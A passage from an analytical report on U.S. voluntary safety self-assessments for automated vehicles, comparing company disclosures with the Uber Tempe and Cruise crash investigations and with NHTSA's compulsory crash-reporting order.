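NHTSA rejected the IIHS and NTSB proposals, saying that a renewal could not change the 2017 guidance. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the fuller justification it sent to the White House budget office, states more bluntly than the public notice that revisions of the guidance were "not underway". The assessments would stay voluntary because the guidance made them voluntary, and they were not subject to federal approval. This is reasonable as a point of procedure, but it does not explain why NHTSA, which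 wrote the guidance, had not begun to revise it in the five years since the NTSB's recommendations. The renewed approval lasts until April 2028.

### The case for a voluntary format

NHTSA's main argument is still the one from its 2017 guidance, that no single standard exists for judging a company's methods. That is a reason to doubt the NTSB's proposal that NHTSA decide whether each company's safeguards are adequate. Becic acknowledged the same difficulty when he described investigators asking how to judge a developer's precautions without standards or assessment protocols. But the lack of a standard is a weak argument against requiring publication, since NHTSA could require every developer to publish a document without grading any of them. A publication requirement alone might not achieve much, however, because companies could meet it with marketing material. Becic said that some of the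 existing documents were detailed and technical, while others were marketing brochures.

NHTSA also values flexibility, which lets small companies write a document that suits their resources. The agency argues that each company should publish as its own work develops, and it warned in 2021 that a fixed schedule might leave gaps in information. By its own account, though, the flexible arrangement had produced no full updates in seven years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, nevertheless called the voluntary approach "highly effective" and wanted NHTSA to keep it.

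NHTSA staff make some use of the documents in research meetings with developers, where they ask about testing and the company's safety case. The agency estimates that reading one document thoroughly takes less than an hour, and it puts the total cost to the federal government at $256.24 for four documents a year. Public interest seems modest as well. The index received 33,832 page views between January 2018 and late December 2020, or about 31 a day.

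The states have perhaps the most practical use for a VSSA, because they can refuse permission to test. When the programme began, state officials told NHTSA that they would use VSSAs to assess the safety of automated vehicles on their roads, and that states with permit systems planned to read them before issuing a permit. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol wrote in support of continuing to collect VSSAs. NHTSA's accounts of what states do with them vary. In its 2025 submission to the budget office, the agency wrote that states with permit systems review the VSSA before issuing a permit, but in a notice published that February it wrote that some states "may consider" it. The notice contains no example of a state that refused a permit, or attached conditions to one, because of something in a VSSA. A state that did so would be using a document that no federal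 official had evaluated.

In summer 2026, less than two years after saying that no revision was underway, NHTSA announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it would replace the 2017 guidance. It plans to release drafts chapter by chapter and take comments for a year before combining them. The new guidance will still be voluntary, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight. The topics announced so far include remote assistance, software updates, safety management systems and dealings with emergency responders, but not the publication of crash and exposure data. IIHS and the NTSB can now repeat their requests as comments on the drafts, and NHTSA can no longer answer that no revision is underway.

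## What vehicle self-assessments say

There seems to be no systematic study of what VSSAs contain. Searches found no published study that checks every document against the same list of questions, such as whether it gives a crash rate, so nobody can say what share of the documents contain test results or whether a weak one is typical. The available evidence is a handful of comments by people who have read some of the documents, one academic study of a wider set of industry publications, and the documents themselves.

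### Verdicts from readers

The most common criticism is that VSSAs resemble advertising. In January 2018, when only Waymo had published one, John Simpson of the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog said that Waymo's "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. By that September, GM and Ford had added documents of 33 and 44 pages, but Simpson complained that none of the three showed "what kinds of tests have been passed", according to Laing (2018), *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports*. He attributed this to the lack of real standards for what a company should include.

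Becic, the NTSB project manager, limited this criticism to some of the documents as early as 2019. Electrek quotes him as calling the 16 then available "kind of all over the place". NACTO's *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing*, a statement from an association of city transport officials, repeats the brochure comparison. The criticism comes largely from two men, so it may be less widespread than the number of quotations suggests. Becic's quoted remarks don't identify which documents he meant, so nobody can check his judgement against them.

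The Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy think tank, gave a more favourable account in *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* (2020). It found that VSSAs had generally become fuller over time and that BMW's was among the most thorough so far. BMW's level 3 system would let drivers look away from the road until the car prompted them to take over, but even this VSSA gave the time they would have to do so only as "several seconds". A distracted driver could avoid a crash with ten seconds' warning but not with three. BMW also described training for dealers and customers, but did not explain how second-hand buyers would learn to use the system.

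Readers can learn a fair amount about a company's plans from its self-assessment. An early comparison of the Waymo, Ford and GM documents in Traffic Technology Today found that all three companies were testing level 4 vehicles within mapped parts of cities and intended to run robotaxi services instead of selling the vehicles to individuals. According to the comparison, GM also promised less congestion without explaining how its vehicles would reduce it. The comparison does not cover how well any of the vehicles drove.

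### A study of the industry's publications

Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) came closest to a systematic analysis in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*. They asked the 66 companies that held a California testing permit in June 2020 for business and technical reports from the previous five years, and searched the companies' websites. They kept only documents they could save as PDFs, which left 86 documents from 29 companies.

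The researchers read the self-assessments for 21 ethical issues, which they adapted from an earlier review of AI ethics guidelines. They then compared their reading with the results of an automated keyword search for each issue. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, and none addressed fairness or hidden costs. The tone was overwhelmingly positive, which the researchers linked to the intended readers: investors, consumers and regulators. Several companies still acknowledged that automated vehicles would crash.

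These results show what companies choose to talk about. The main count records how many companies addressed an issue, so a company that calls safety its top priority counts the same as one that publishes its crash rate. The study was about ethics and was not designed to test whether the safety claims were true.

The study also covers much more than VSSAs. Fourteen of its 29 companies had written or co-written one of the 16 VSSAs that Williams listed in June 2019, and BMW published its own the following year. But most of the study's 86 documents must have been something else, because only about 23 developers had published a VSSA by mid-2020. Of the 19 industry documents in the reference list, eight are VSSAs: those of AutoX, Ford, GM, Nuro, Nvidia, Uber and Zoox, and the one that Mercedes-Benz wrote with Bosch. The others include sustainability reports and a financial filing by Nissan. The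 findings on tone may well hold for VSSAs too, but the study does not report results for VSSAs separately.

One of its comparisons shows that a VSSA can be informative. AutoX wrote that its remote operators could correct or overwrite the software's decisions. Other companies left the final decision to the vehicle, and Waymo (2020) likewise says its vehicles remain responsible for driving while remote staff supply information about the road. After a crash, an investigator would want to know which arrangement applied, and both the AutoX and Waymo documents include this information.

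### Four companies on validation

The general verdicts are easier to judge against specific passages. The four documents discussed here come from Waymo; Motional, a robotaxi venture of Hyundai and the parts supplier Aptiv; Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks; and Apple, which was testing cars at the time. They are examples, not a random sample of the 36 or more disclosures that companies have published. The comparison covers two of NHTSA's twelve elements: validation methods (how the company tests its system) and fallback (what happens when the system fails).

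Apple (2019) opens with the hope that automated driving will "greatly enhance the human experience". 9to5Mac found that the seven-page document offered little insight into how Apple's system differed from its competitors'. MacRumors' *Apple Shares White Paper on Self-Driving Car Safety* (2019) quotes a promise that all software changes first go through "rigorous and comprehensive simulation testing". An auditor with Apple's release records could check whether any change had skipped simulation, but could not test whether the simulation was "rigorous". Waymo also calls its release process rigorous, and Motional uses the word for its safety sign-off.

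*A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023), from the truck developer Waabi, explains that the company does most of its testing in a simulator and keeps road tests mainly for final validation. It says that each truck goes through "countless driving situations" in the simulator before it reaches the road, which enables it to "safely navigate any scenario it might encounter". Waabi writes "countless" where it should give a figure for the amount of testing. The claim about "any scenario" is so broad that no finite set of tests could confirm it beforehand, though a single bad crash would refute it. A reader would need to know how closely the simulator's predictions match what the trucks do on real roads. Motional is more candid about this and warns that simulation relies on models that only approximate the physical world.

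Waymo gives many more numbers. It reports more than 20 million miles driven on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. An appendix lists 47 driving skills that the company tests, from merging at high speed to responding to school buses, and NHTSA recommended 28 of them. The document does not give a pass rate for any of the 47, or the number of crashes in the 20 million miles, so a reader cannot work out a crash rate.

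Some of Waymo's figures also contradict each other. The company's private test track covers 91 acres on one page and 113 on another. The number of simulation scenarios Waymo had developed there is more than 20,000 in one place and more than 40,000 in another. Its software drives around 20 million simulated miles a day according to the main text, but up to 8 million according to a caption. An infographic near the front says that 12 billion Americans over 40 have impaired vision. The size of a test track has little to do with safety, but the errors suggest that nobody checked the document closely.

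The paragraph about the track appears twice in almost the same words, so the conflicting figures are probably left over from an earlier edition. Waymo (2017) had published a version with much the same headings three years before. Waymo therefore did update its full VSSA, although NHTSA knew of no company that had. The newer edition is dated, but it doesn't identify the software version it describes or list the changes to the text.

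Motional (2021) is the most technical of the four. It cites ISO 26262, an international standard for preventing hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. Motional supplements that standard with ISO 21448, then still in development, which covers hazards that arise even when a car works as designed, such as misjudging a pedestrian. The company adds that outside experts review and certify its processes and products under ISO 26262, but the passage does not name them, which makes the claim harder to check.

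Motional also comes closest to setting a limit. It aims, at a minimum, for "a positive risk balance", meaning that the car should cause less harm than an average human driver, and it wants to show this with high statistical confidence. But the company does not give the human crash rate it would use or the level of confidence it would require, and it reserves the right to "sharpen this target" later. It explains that the industry was still debating what rate of unknown hazards would be acceptable. That may be a fair reason for not having a figure, but without one the company can decide after seeing the results whether it has met its aim.

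Motional's chief executive reports in a letter that its vehicles have driven more than one million autonomous miles with "zero at-fault incidents". This is one of the few claims in the four documents that give both a count of events and a measure of exposure, so readers can work out how much it proves. With no events in a million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, including crashes that were somebody else's fault. The record is therefore compatible with a system that causes more crashes than human drivers do. The letter doesn't define an incident or explain who decided whether the car was at fault.

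According to Motional's validation chapter, the company's safety drivers take over well before anything dangerous happens, so Motional cannot directly observe what the car would have done without them. A clean testing record therefore reflects the performance of both the car and the driver. Yet the executive summary states that road testing demonstrates the system is on average "as safe as or safer than human drivers". Someone who read only the summary would have more confidence in the system than the later chapter supports.

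The company describes several ways to get around the problem. It recreates takeovers in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. It also counts more frequent warning signs, such as near-collisions and breaches of driving rules. In "shadow mode" tests, the backup system runs without control of the car, and engineers compare its recorded decisions with what was happening on the road. The comparison shows when the backup would have braked unnecessarily or failed to brake for a real obstacle. An engineer could learn a good deal from this account, but the chapter includes no results, so readers can't tell how often the backup would have failed.

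### What happens when the system fails

The fallback in Apple's test cars was a safety driver, who was always behind the wheel and got visual and audible alerts when they needed to take over, according to Digital Trends. The same month, separate figures from California's Department of Motor Vehicles showed how often the cars needed that fallback, with an average of 1.1 miles between disengagements, according to 9to5Mac. Disengagements are a poor basis for ranking companies, but this number would give a reader a much better idea of how far the system was from driving alone.

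Waymo describes a car that must handle problems without human help. If it can't continue a trip, it must be able to reach a safe stop, and a second computer can bring it to one if the main computer fails. Braking, steering and power also have backup systems. An inspector with access to the vehicle could discover whether any of these claims about equipment were false. The passage gives less information about performance. It mentions "thousands of checks every second" for faults, but not how often the cars had to stop, how many stopped in a live traffic lane, or whether a backup had ever failed.

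The document also gives some indication of how much experience lay behind this fallback. In early 2020, Waymo One, Waymo's ride-hailing service around Phoenix, provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week. Between 5% and 10% of these, or 50 to 200 a week, had no driver, and they were part of a programme for early riders. Most of the 20 million road miles therefore probably had a trained driver on board, and are weak evidence of how well the car manages when nobody can take over.

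Motional is more specific about how the car behaves, with a diagram that pairs examples of failures with responses. A car that loses one radar finishes its ride if another radar covers the same area, and then requests maintenance. A car that loses its main lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, pulls onto the shoulder and stops if it can't detect its surroundings well enough without it. If the backup system detects an object, the car stops immediately in its lane. Bystanders could notice some departures from these rules, such as a car that keeps driving on a burst tyre.

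Whether such a sighting would prove the document wrong depends on the stage of development. When Motional tests with a safety driver, the driver is the main fallback. At the prototype stage, a separate system stops the car if it detects a likely collision or a critical failure, and a trained attendant is still on board. The car must reach a safe state by itself after any failure only in the final service. So much of the passage describes what the company intended to build. Like Waymo's, it does not report how often a fallback worked.

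The table shows which passages offer something to check. A "no" applies to the passages discussed here and not to the whole document.

| Passage | Number | Limit | Exposure figure | Named standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, validation | Numbers of tests, but no results | No | 20 million road miles | US vehicle standards, for the base vehicle only |
| Waymo, fallback | "Thousands" of checks a second | No | No | No |
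| Motional, validation | Zero at-fault incidents | Better than average human driving, without a figure | Over 1 million miles | ISO 26262 and others |
| Motional, fallback | No | No | No | ISO 26262 |
| Waabi, validation | No | No | No | No |
| Apple, validation | No | No | No | No |
| Apple, fallback | No | No | No | No |

The passages from Waabi and Apple only describe a process, and Motional's passage on fallback adds little more than a standard and some examples. No passage contains a numerical limit, so none of the four companies would have to admit that its system had failed, whatever the test results.

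### The case for a summary

NHTSA can reply that it never asked for test results, only for a summary for the public. Williams described the agency's template as flexible and as an example of the "summary information" that companies could share. By that standard, a brochure is not necessarily a failure. Still, some of the documents are poor public summaries. Motional's opens with a list of 24 acronyms, few of which the public would recognize. Waymo's covers Braille labels and the popularity of robotaxis for date nights along with its 47 driving skills, so it is partly the brochure that Simpson saw and partly the technical document that Becic hoped for. Most people would understand a crash rate with a sentence of explanation more easily than an account of hazard analysis.

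Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which NHTSA allows them to do. This is a good reason to leave out software designs or detailed maps, but a weaker reason to leave out results, because a crash rate measures a system's performance without revealing its design. Waymo's VSSA has a page on its sensors, including their range, which a competitor might find more useful than a count of collisions. A few weeks after that edition, Waymo published a count of 18 actual and 29 simulated collisions over more than 6 million miles, according to InfoQ's *Waymo Publishes Autonomous Vehicle Safety Report* (2020). Waymo evidently did not consider the number a secret, and could have included an earlier version of it in the VSSA.

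The stronger defence is that descriptions of a process can be useful to emergency services even when they prove nothing about safety. A fire service can learn from Waymo's document that a car alerts the company's operations centre after a collision, that staff there can speak to the passengers, and that the company offers training and a guide for emergency crews. Police can learn from Motional's that one of its cars may stop in its lane.

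A state official can use such descriptions to decide what to ask for. Motional writes that new software must meet "clear passing criteria" before it goes onto public roads, but does not list them. An official considering a permit could request the criteria, the latest results and the shadow-mode records, and refuse the permit if the company did not provide them. A member of the public could only write to the company, with no way to require an answer.

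## Vehicle safety claims compared with accident investigations

After a serious crash, investigators can obtain vehicle data, video, internal policies and staff interviews that a self-assessment leaves out. Investigations of two American crashes have produced enough of this material to compare with what the companies published or told regulators. In March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless car run by GM's subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road.

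### How the Tempe crash happened

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo driven by Uber's software approached at about 45 mph. One Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

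The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified each object and predicted its path from its likely goal and earlier positions. It first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" before settling on "bicycle" for a time. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or travelling along the next lane while she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted from her likely goal that she would cross, because Uber had not included jaywalking as a possible goal. It could have predicted her path only from her earlier positions, by tracking her consistently as a pedestrian.

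The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent, needless manoeuvre. During that second the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

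The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, according to Volvo's simulations, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving to avoid radar interference. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

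Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test vehicle, one in the driver's seat and one who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more vehicles, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for noting events. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB concluded that the change gave the operator more to do and took away someone who might have spotted the hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

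Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. Its head of operations had that duty among others and had no experience in safety management. The division did have a technical "System Safety" team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Its safety gap was in how it managed the people and procedures on which the tests depended.

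### Policies on paper and in practice

Uber had not published a VSSA when the crash happened. Arizona had not asked it for a safety plan, since the state required no application from companies that tested with a person in the vehicle. The investigators' findings can still be compared with Uber's internal policies.

Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving and could dismiss them for it. Every test vehicle had a camera facing the operator. Uber could truthfully have included both facts in a VSSA, and they would have been reassuring. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched this operator's footage before the crash. Uber's policy provided for drug tests on hiring, at random and after accidents, yet the company never tested her, even after Herzberg's death. The NTSB ruled out operator impairment as a factor,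 but took the missing tests as a sign that the written policies had little effect in practice.

Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorized dummies for practice, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. But the company had not designed its software to account for them. A VSSA could have described the training accurately, and readers would probably have assumed that the software could handle jaywalkers too.

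Some people inside the company had information that would have been more useful to an outsider. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that, days before the crash, a manager in the self-driving division sent executives an 890-word email warning of safety concerns. NHTSA's guidance did not ask companies to disclose internal warnings.

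### The self-assessment that followed

Uber published its VSSA on 2 November 2018, seven and a half months after the crash, as it sought to resume road testing. Readers therefore cannot use the document to test whether Uber's earlier practice matched its public claims. It is mainly useful as a record of what Uber promised to do differently.

Uber's safety report promised a crew of two "mission specialists". According to the AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*, the one in the left seat would take manual control when the car met a situation it could not handle, such as a blocked road, and the other would report the blockage. A bystander can check the crew size by counting the people in the front seats. The NTSB reported that Uber did go back to two people per vehicle when it resumed testing that December. Uber had also installed a camera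 system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had also changed the software. The new version could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber later simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, and the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. This suggests that Uber had fixed the faults that investigators knew about. It is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar hazards, because Uber ran the test itself on a crash whose details it already knew.

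The VSSA was less specific about overall performance. Uber wrote that showing its cars were safer than human drivers would require "tractable, credible metrics", and cited the RAND study it had prompted. But Uber did not fully develop its own metrics, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). At the same time, Uber published an outside law firm's review of its safety culture, which none of the five companies with earlier VSSAs had done. In June 2019, Uber was still developing a safety case to show that it met its five principles, such as being "fail-safe" and "resilient", according to slides by Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*.

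In August 2020, nine months after the NTSB adopted its findings, Uber expanded the VSSA. It added a framework for its safety case, which it promised to open to peer review, along with new safety management procedures and an independent advisory board, according to The Star's *Uber expands self-driving safety report after NTSB slams culture* (2020). Uber had taken more than a year to respond to NHTSA's September 2017 invitation. A death and a critical federal report appear to have done more than that invitation to make the company disclose information. NHTSA's index no longer lists either edition.

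### Recommendations H-19-47 and H-19-48

As a result of its Tempe investigation, the NTSB proposed that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory (H-19-47) and evaluate them continuously (H-19-48). The evaluation would cover, among other safeguards, how well the company monitored its operators' attention. The existing guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether such monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate".

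NHTSA declined on 6 March 2020. Its acting administrator, James Owens, repeated the agency's argument about the lack of an agreed standard and called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. NHTSA said it would reconsider once there was more consensus. It asked the NTSB to classify this response as "acceptable", but by February 2021 the NTSB had classified it as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

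Both recommendations still appear to be open. In August 2026, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a web page on its automated-vehicle investigations, listed closing dates for some other Tempe recommendations but not for these two. The board also wrote on the page that the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information.

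An official could have found several of the problems in Tempe by asking how many people were in the car, who was in charge of safety, and how often anyone watched the camera footage. These questions don't require a standard measure of how well a system perceives its surroundings, which the NTSB acknowledged would be hard to devise.

Pennsylvania was already reviewing companies' plans without a federal standard. By November 2019, six developers had applied to test there, and the state's transport department had asked each for more documents or clarification before granting a permit. The law did not require a permit, but the developers wanted the state's approval. The NTSB cautioned that nobody had comprehensively studied whether such state rules make testing safer.

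Compulsory submission alone would not have been enough. A reviewer would have found a sensible rule with a severe penalty in Uber's phone policy, but only the records of camera checks would have shown that Uber hardly enforced it.

A crash in Las Vegas shows that compulsory statements can also be misleading. The transport company Keolis ran an automated shuttle there that had no steering wheel. To import it, Keolis had to file a declaration with NHTSA, which said that trained attendants would always be on board and in a position to take control if necessary. The shuttle had a minor crash on its first day of operation, and investigators found that the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller. The NTSB pointed this out in 2021 when it called NHTSA's view of how carefully companies prepare for road tests "probably unrealistic".

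### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

GM published its VSSA in 2018, five years before the crash, so readers could not have learned from it how the 2023 software would behave. Even a current VSSA might not have helped, because a reader could have known that Cruise cars pull over after a crash without foreseeing this result. Pulling over is a natural response to NHTSA's guidance on fallback and post-crash behaviour. It became dangerous here because the car had misjudged the collision and did not recognize that a person was underneath.

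Cruise got into legal trouble over its account of the crash. Its staff met state and federal officials the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said the video it saw at its meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but had not mentioned the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

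The written record was less ambiguous. NHTSA's Standing General Order obliged Cruise to report the crash within a day and to update its report after ten days. Cruise left the dragging out both times. The consequences came from four authorities:

| Date | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver |
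| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million civil penalty |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

In the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. NHTSA's consent order also required Cruise to submit a plan for complying with the reporting rules and to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Because of its breach, Cruise had to give NHTSA some of the information that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later asked the agency to seek from every developer.

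NHTSA could impose its penalty because the order required Cruise to describe the crash, and leaving out the dragging breached that order. If Cruise had left the same fact out of a VSSA, it would not have broken any reporting rule. A company can still be sued if a voluntary statement deceives customers or investors, and knowingly lying to federal officials can be a crime even when nobody required the statement. But it is much harder to punish a company for leaving out something it had no duty to include.

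A company that explains an incident only to the public can get it wrong, as an earlier case at Uber shows. In December 2016, Uber's test cars ran red lights in San Francisco. Fortune recounts that Uber first blamed one of its drivers, but the automated system was at fault. The Standing General Order did not exist until 2021, so it did not require Uber to give NHTSA an account that officials could compare with the car's data.

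Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which is small for a company owned by GM. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in San Francisco. The video mattered as much as the legal duty to report, because it showed that Cruise's account was incomplete. The DMV obtained the full recording within two weeks of the crash.

### How common such gaps might be

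These cases show that a company's practice can fall well short of its policies and that its account of a crash can leave out the worst part, but they don't show how often this happens. Investigators went to Tempe and San Francisco because someone had been badly hurt, so the cases are not a representative sample of developers. Investigators rarely examine companies that have not had a serious crash, whether those companies kept their promises or were careless and lucky.

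Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, they had covered 560,000 miles without a death. By the formula of 3 divided by the number of miles, this record was compatible with a death rate of up to 5.4 per million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. An outsider who took the record as proof that Uber's safeguards worked would have been wrong.

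Uber could not tell how often its operators broke the phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them by checking video, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, and it kept a record only when it found one, so the total number of checks is unknown. Uber would have had to review a random sample of its footage to estimate the violation rate. Similarly, a regulator that wanted to know how common such gaps are across the industry would have to inspect a random sample of developers, including those that have never had a serious crash.

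## What compulsory crash, mileage and test reports add

Accident investigators study one company at a time, usually after someone has been badly hurt. Compulsory reports cover many more companies and much less serious events. In the United States, the main ones are the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order and the operating data that California's DMV collects from companies with permits. These reports give outsiders facts that a company can leave out of a self-assessment. But both agencies warn that they did not design the data to compare companies, and the federal reports don't include mileage.

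### How a crash becomes a federal report

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under a law that lets it require reports from "any person". NHTSA's older early-warning reports were of little use for automated vehicles because, according to the agency, companies filed them only quarterly, did not have to say whether a vehicle was automated, and reported a death only if someone had alleged a defect.

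The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, including vehicle manufacturers, developers of automated systems and operators of automated fleets. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

A company's duty starts when it receives "notice" of a crash on a public road. Notice can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. The system must have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software switched itself off just before impact. The type of crash then determines the deadline, as NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out:

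| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of next month |
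| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated vehicle | No report | No report | None |

The company files each report through a web form. If it later learns something materially new about certain items, such as the severity of an injury, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month, but it doesn't have to seek out new information. NHTSA posts the reports every month as spreadsheets, without the exact day of the crash or the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

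### How the order changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment only moved reporting to a new website (*First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2021). The second, which took effect in May 2023, added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

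The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, made the largest cuts to the reporting requirements. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. They also had to report every ADS crash, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it required companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The change seems reasonable, since NHTSA also found that most companies contact it directly after a particularly serious crash.

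The new damage threshold also means that a company whose waiting cars often get bumped from behind will report fewer crashes from June 2025 onwards, even if its cars drive exactly as before. The effect could be large. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Some of these may begin with the automated car braking unnecessarily. NHTSA investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and Cruise had to correct its software. Under the current order, the mildest crashes of this kind would no longer appear in the data.

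Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, objected to another cut, which ended reports on Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a towed vehicle. NHTSA replied to such criticism in May 2026, when it asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years. It had received fourteen comments, most supportive, and kept the order unchanged. The order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

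### Duplicates, unverified entries and missing narratives

Several rows in NHTSA's spreadsheet can describe the same crash. Under earlier versions of the order, a vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of its software and the operator of the fleet could all report the same collision. Now only one of them generally has to, unless another has materially different information. Updates also appear as new versions of a report. In *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, NHTSA says it gives matching reports a shared incident number, but the match can fail if a company enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Some companies also recorded Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse.

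Even the annual total is uncertain. The California State Assembly's paper counts 927 crashes reported by automated-vehicle companies in the twelve months before June 2026, while NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, nearly six times as many. NHTSA's figure may be too high because it is a forecast of paperwork.

NHTSA publishes what companies send without first verifying it. Some commenters asked for independent checks, but the agency answered that these would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It searches police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies didn't report, and it can open an investigation. These checks help NHTSA more than the public, who can't demand the vehicle's data. The gaps in reporting are probably larger for Level 2 cars, because most belong to private owners and a manufacturer whose cars send back little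 data may never learn of a crash. A company with better monitoring can therefore report more crashes and look less safe.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. Withholding the narrative is the most serious of the three. Cruise failed to tell NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian, a fact that belonged in the narrative. If a company reported such a fact today but claimed confidentiality, NHTSA would know about it, but the public might not. The narrative stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

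Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in 2025, while Waymo's narratives were public in the same files. More detail on Tesla's crashes has since emerged, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four further reports, including one classified as a collision involving a remote operator. NHTSA marks each redaction, so anyone can count them by company, but they have to repeat the count as the agency rules on claims and companies change their approach.

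### California's disengagement reports

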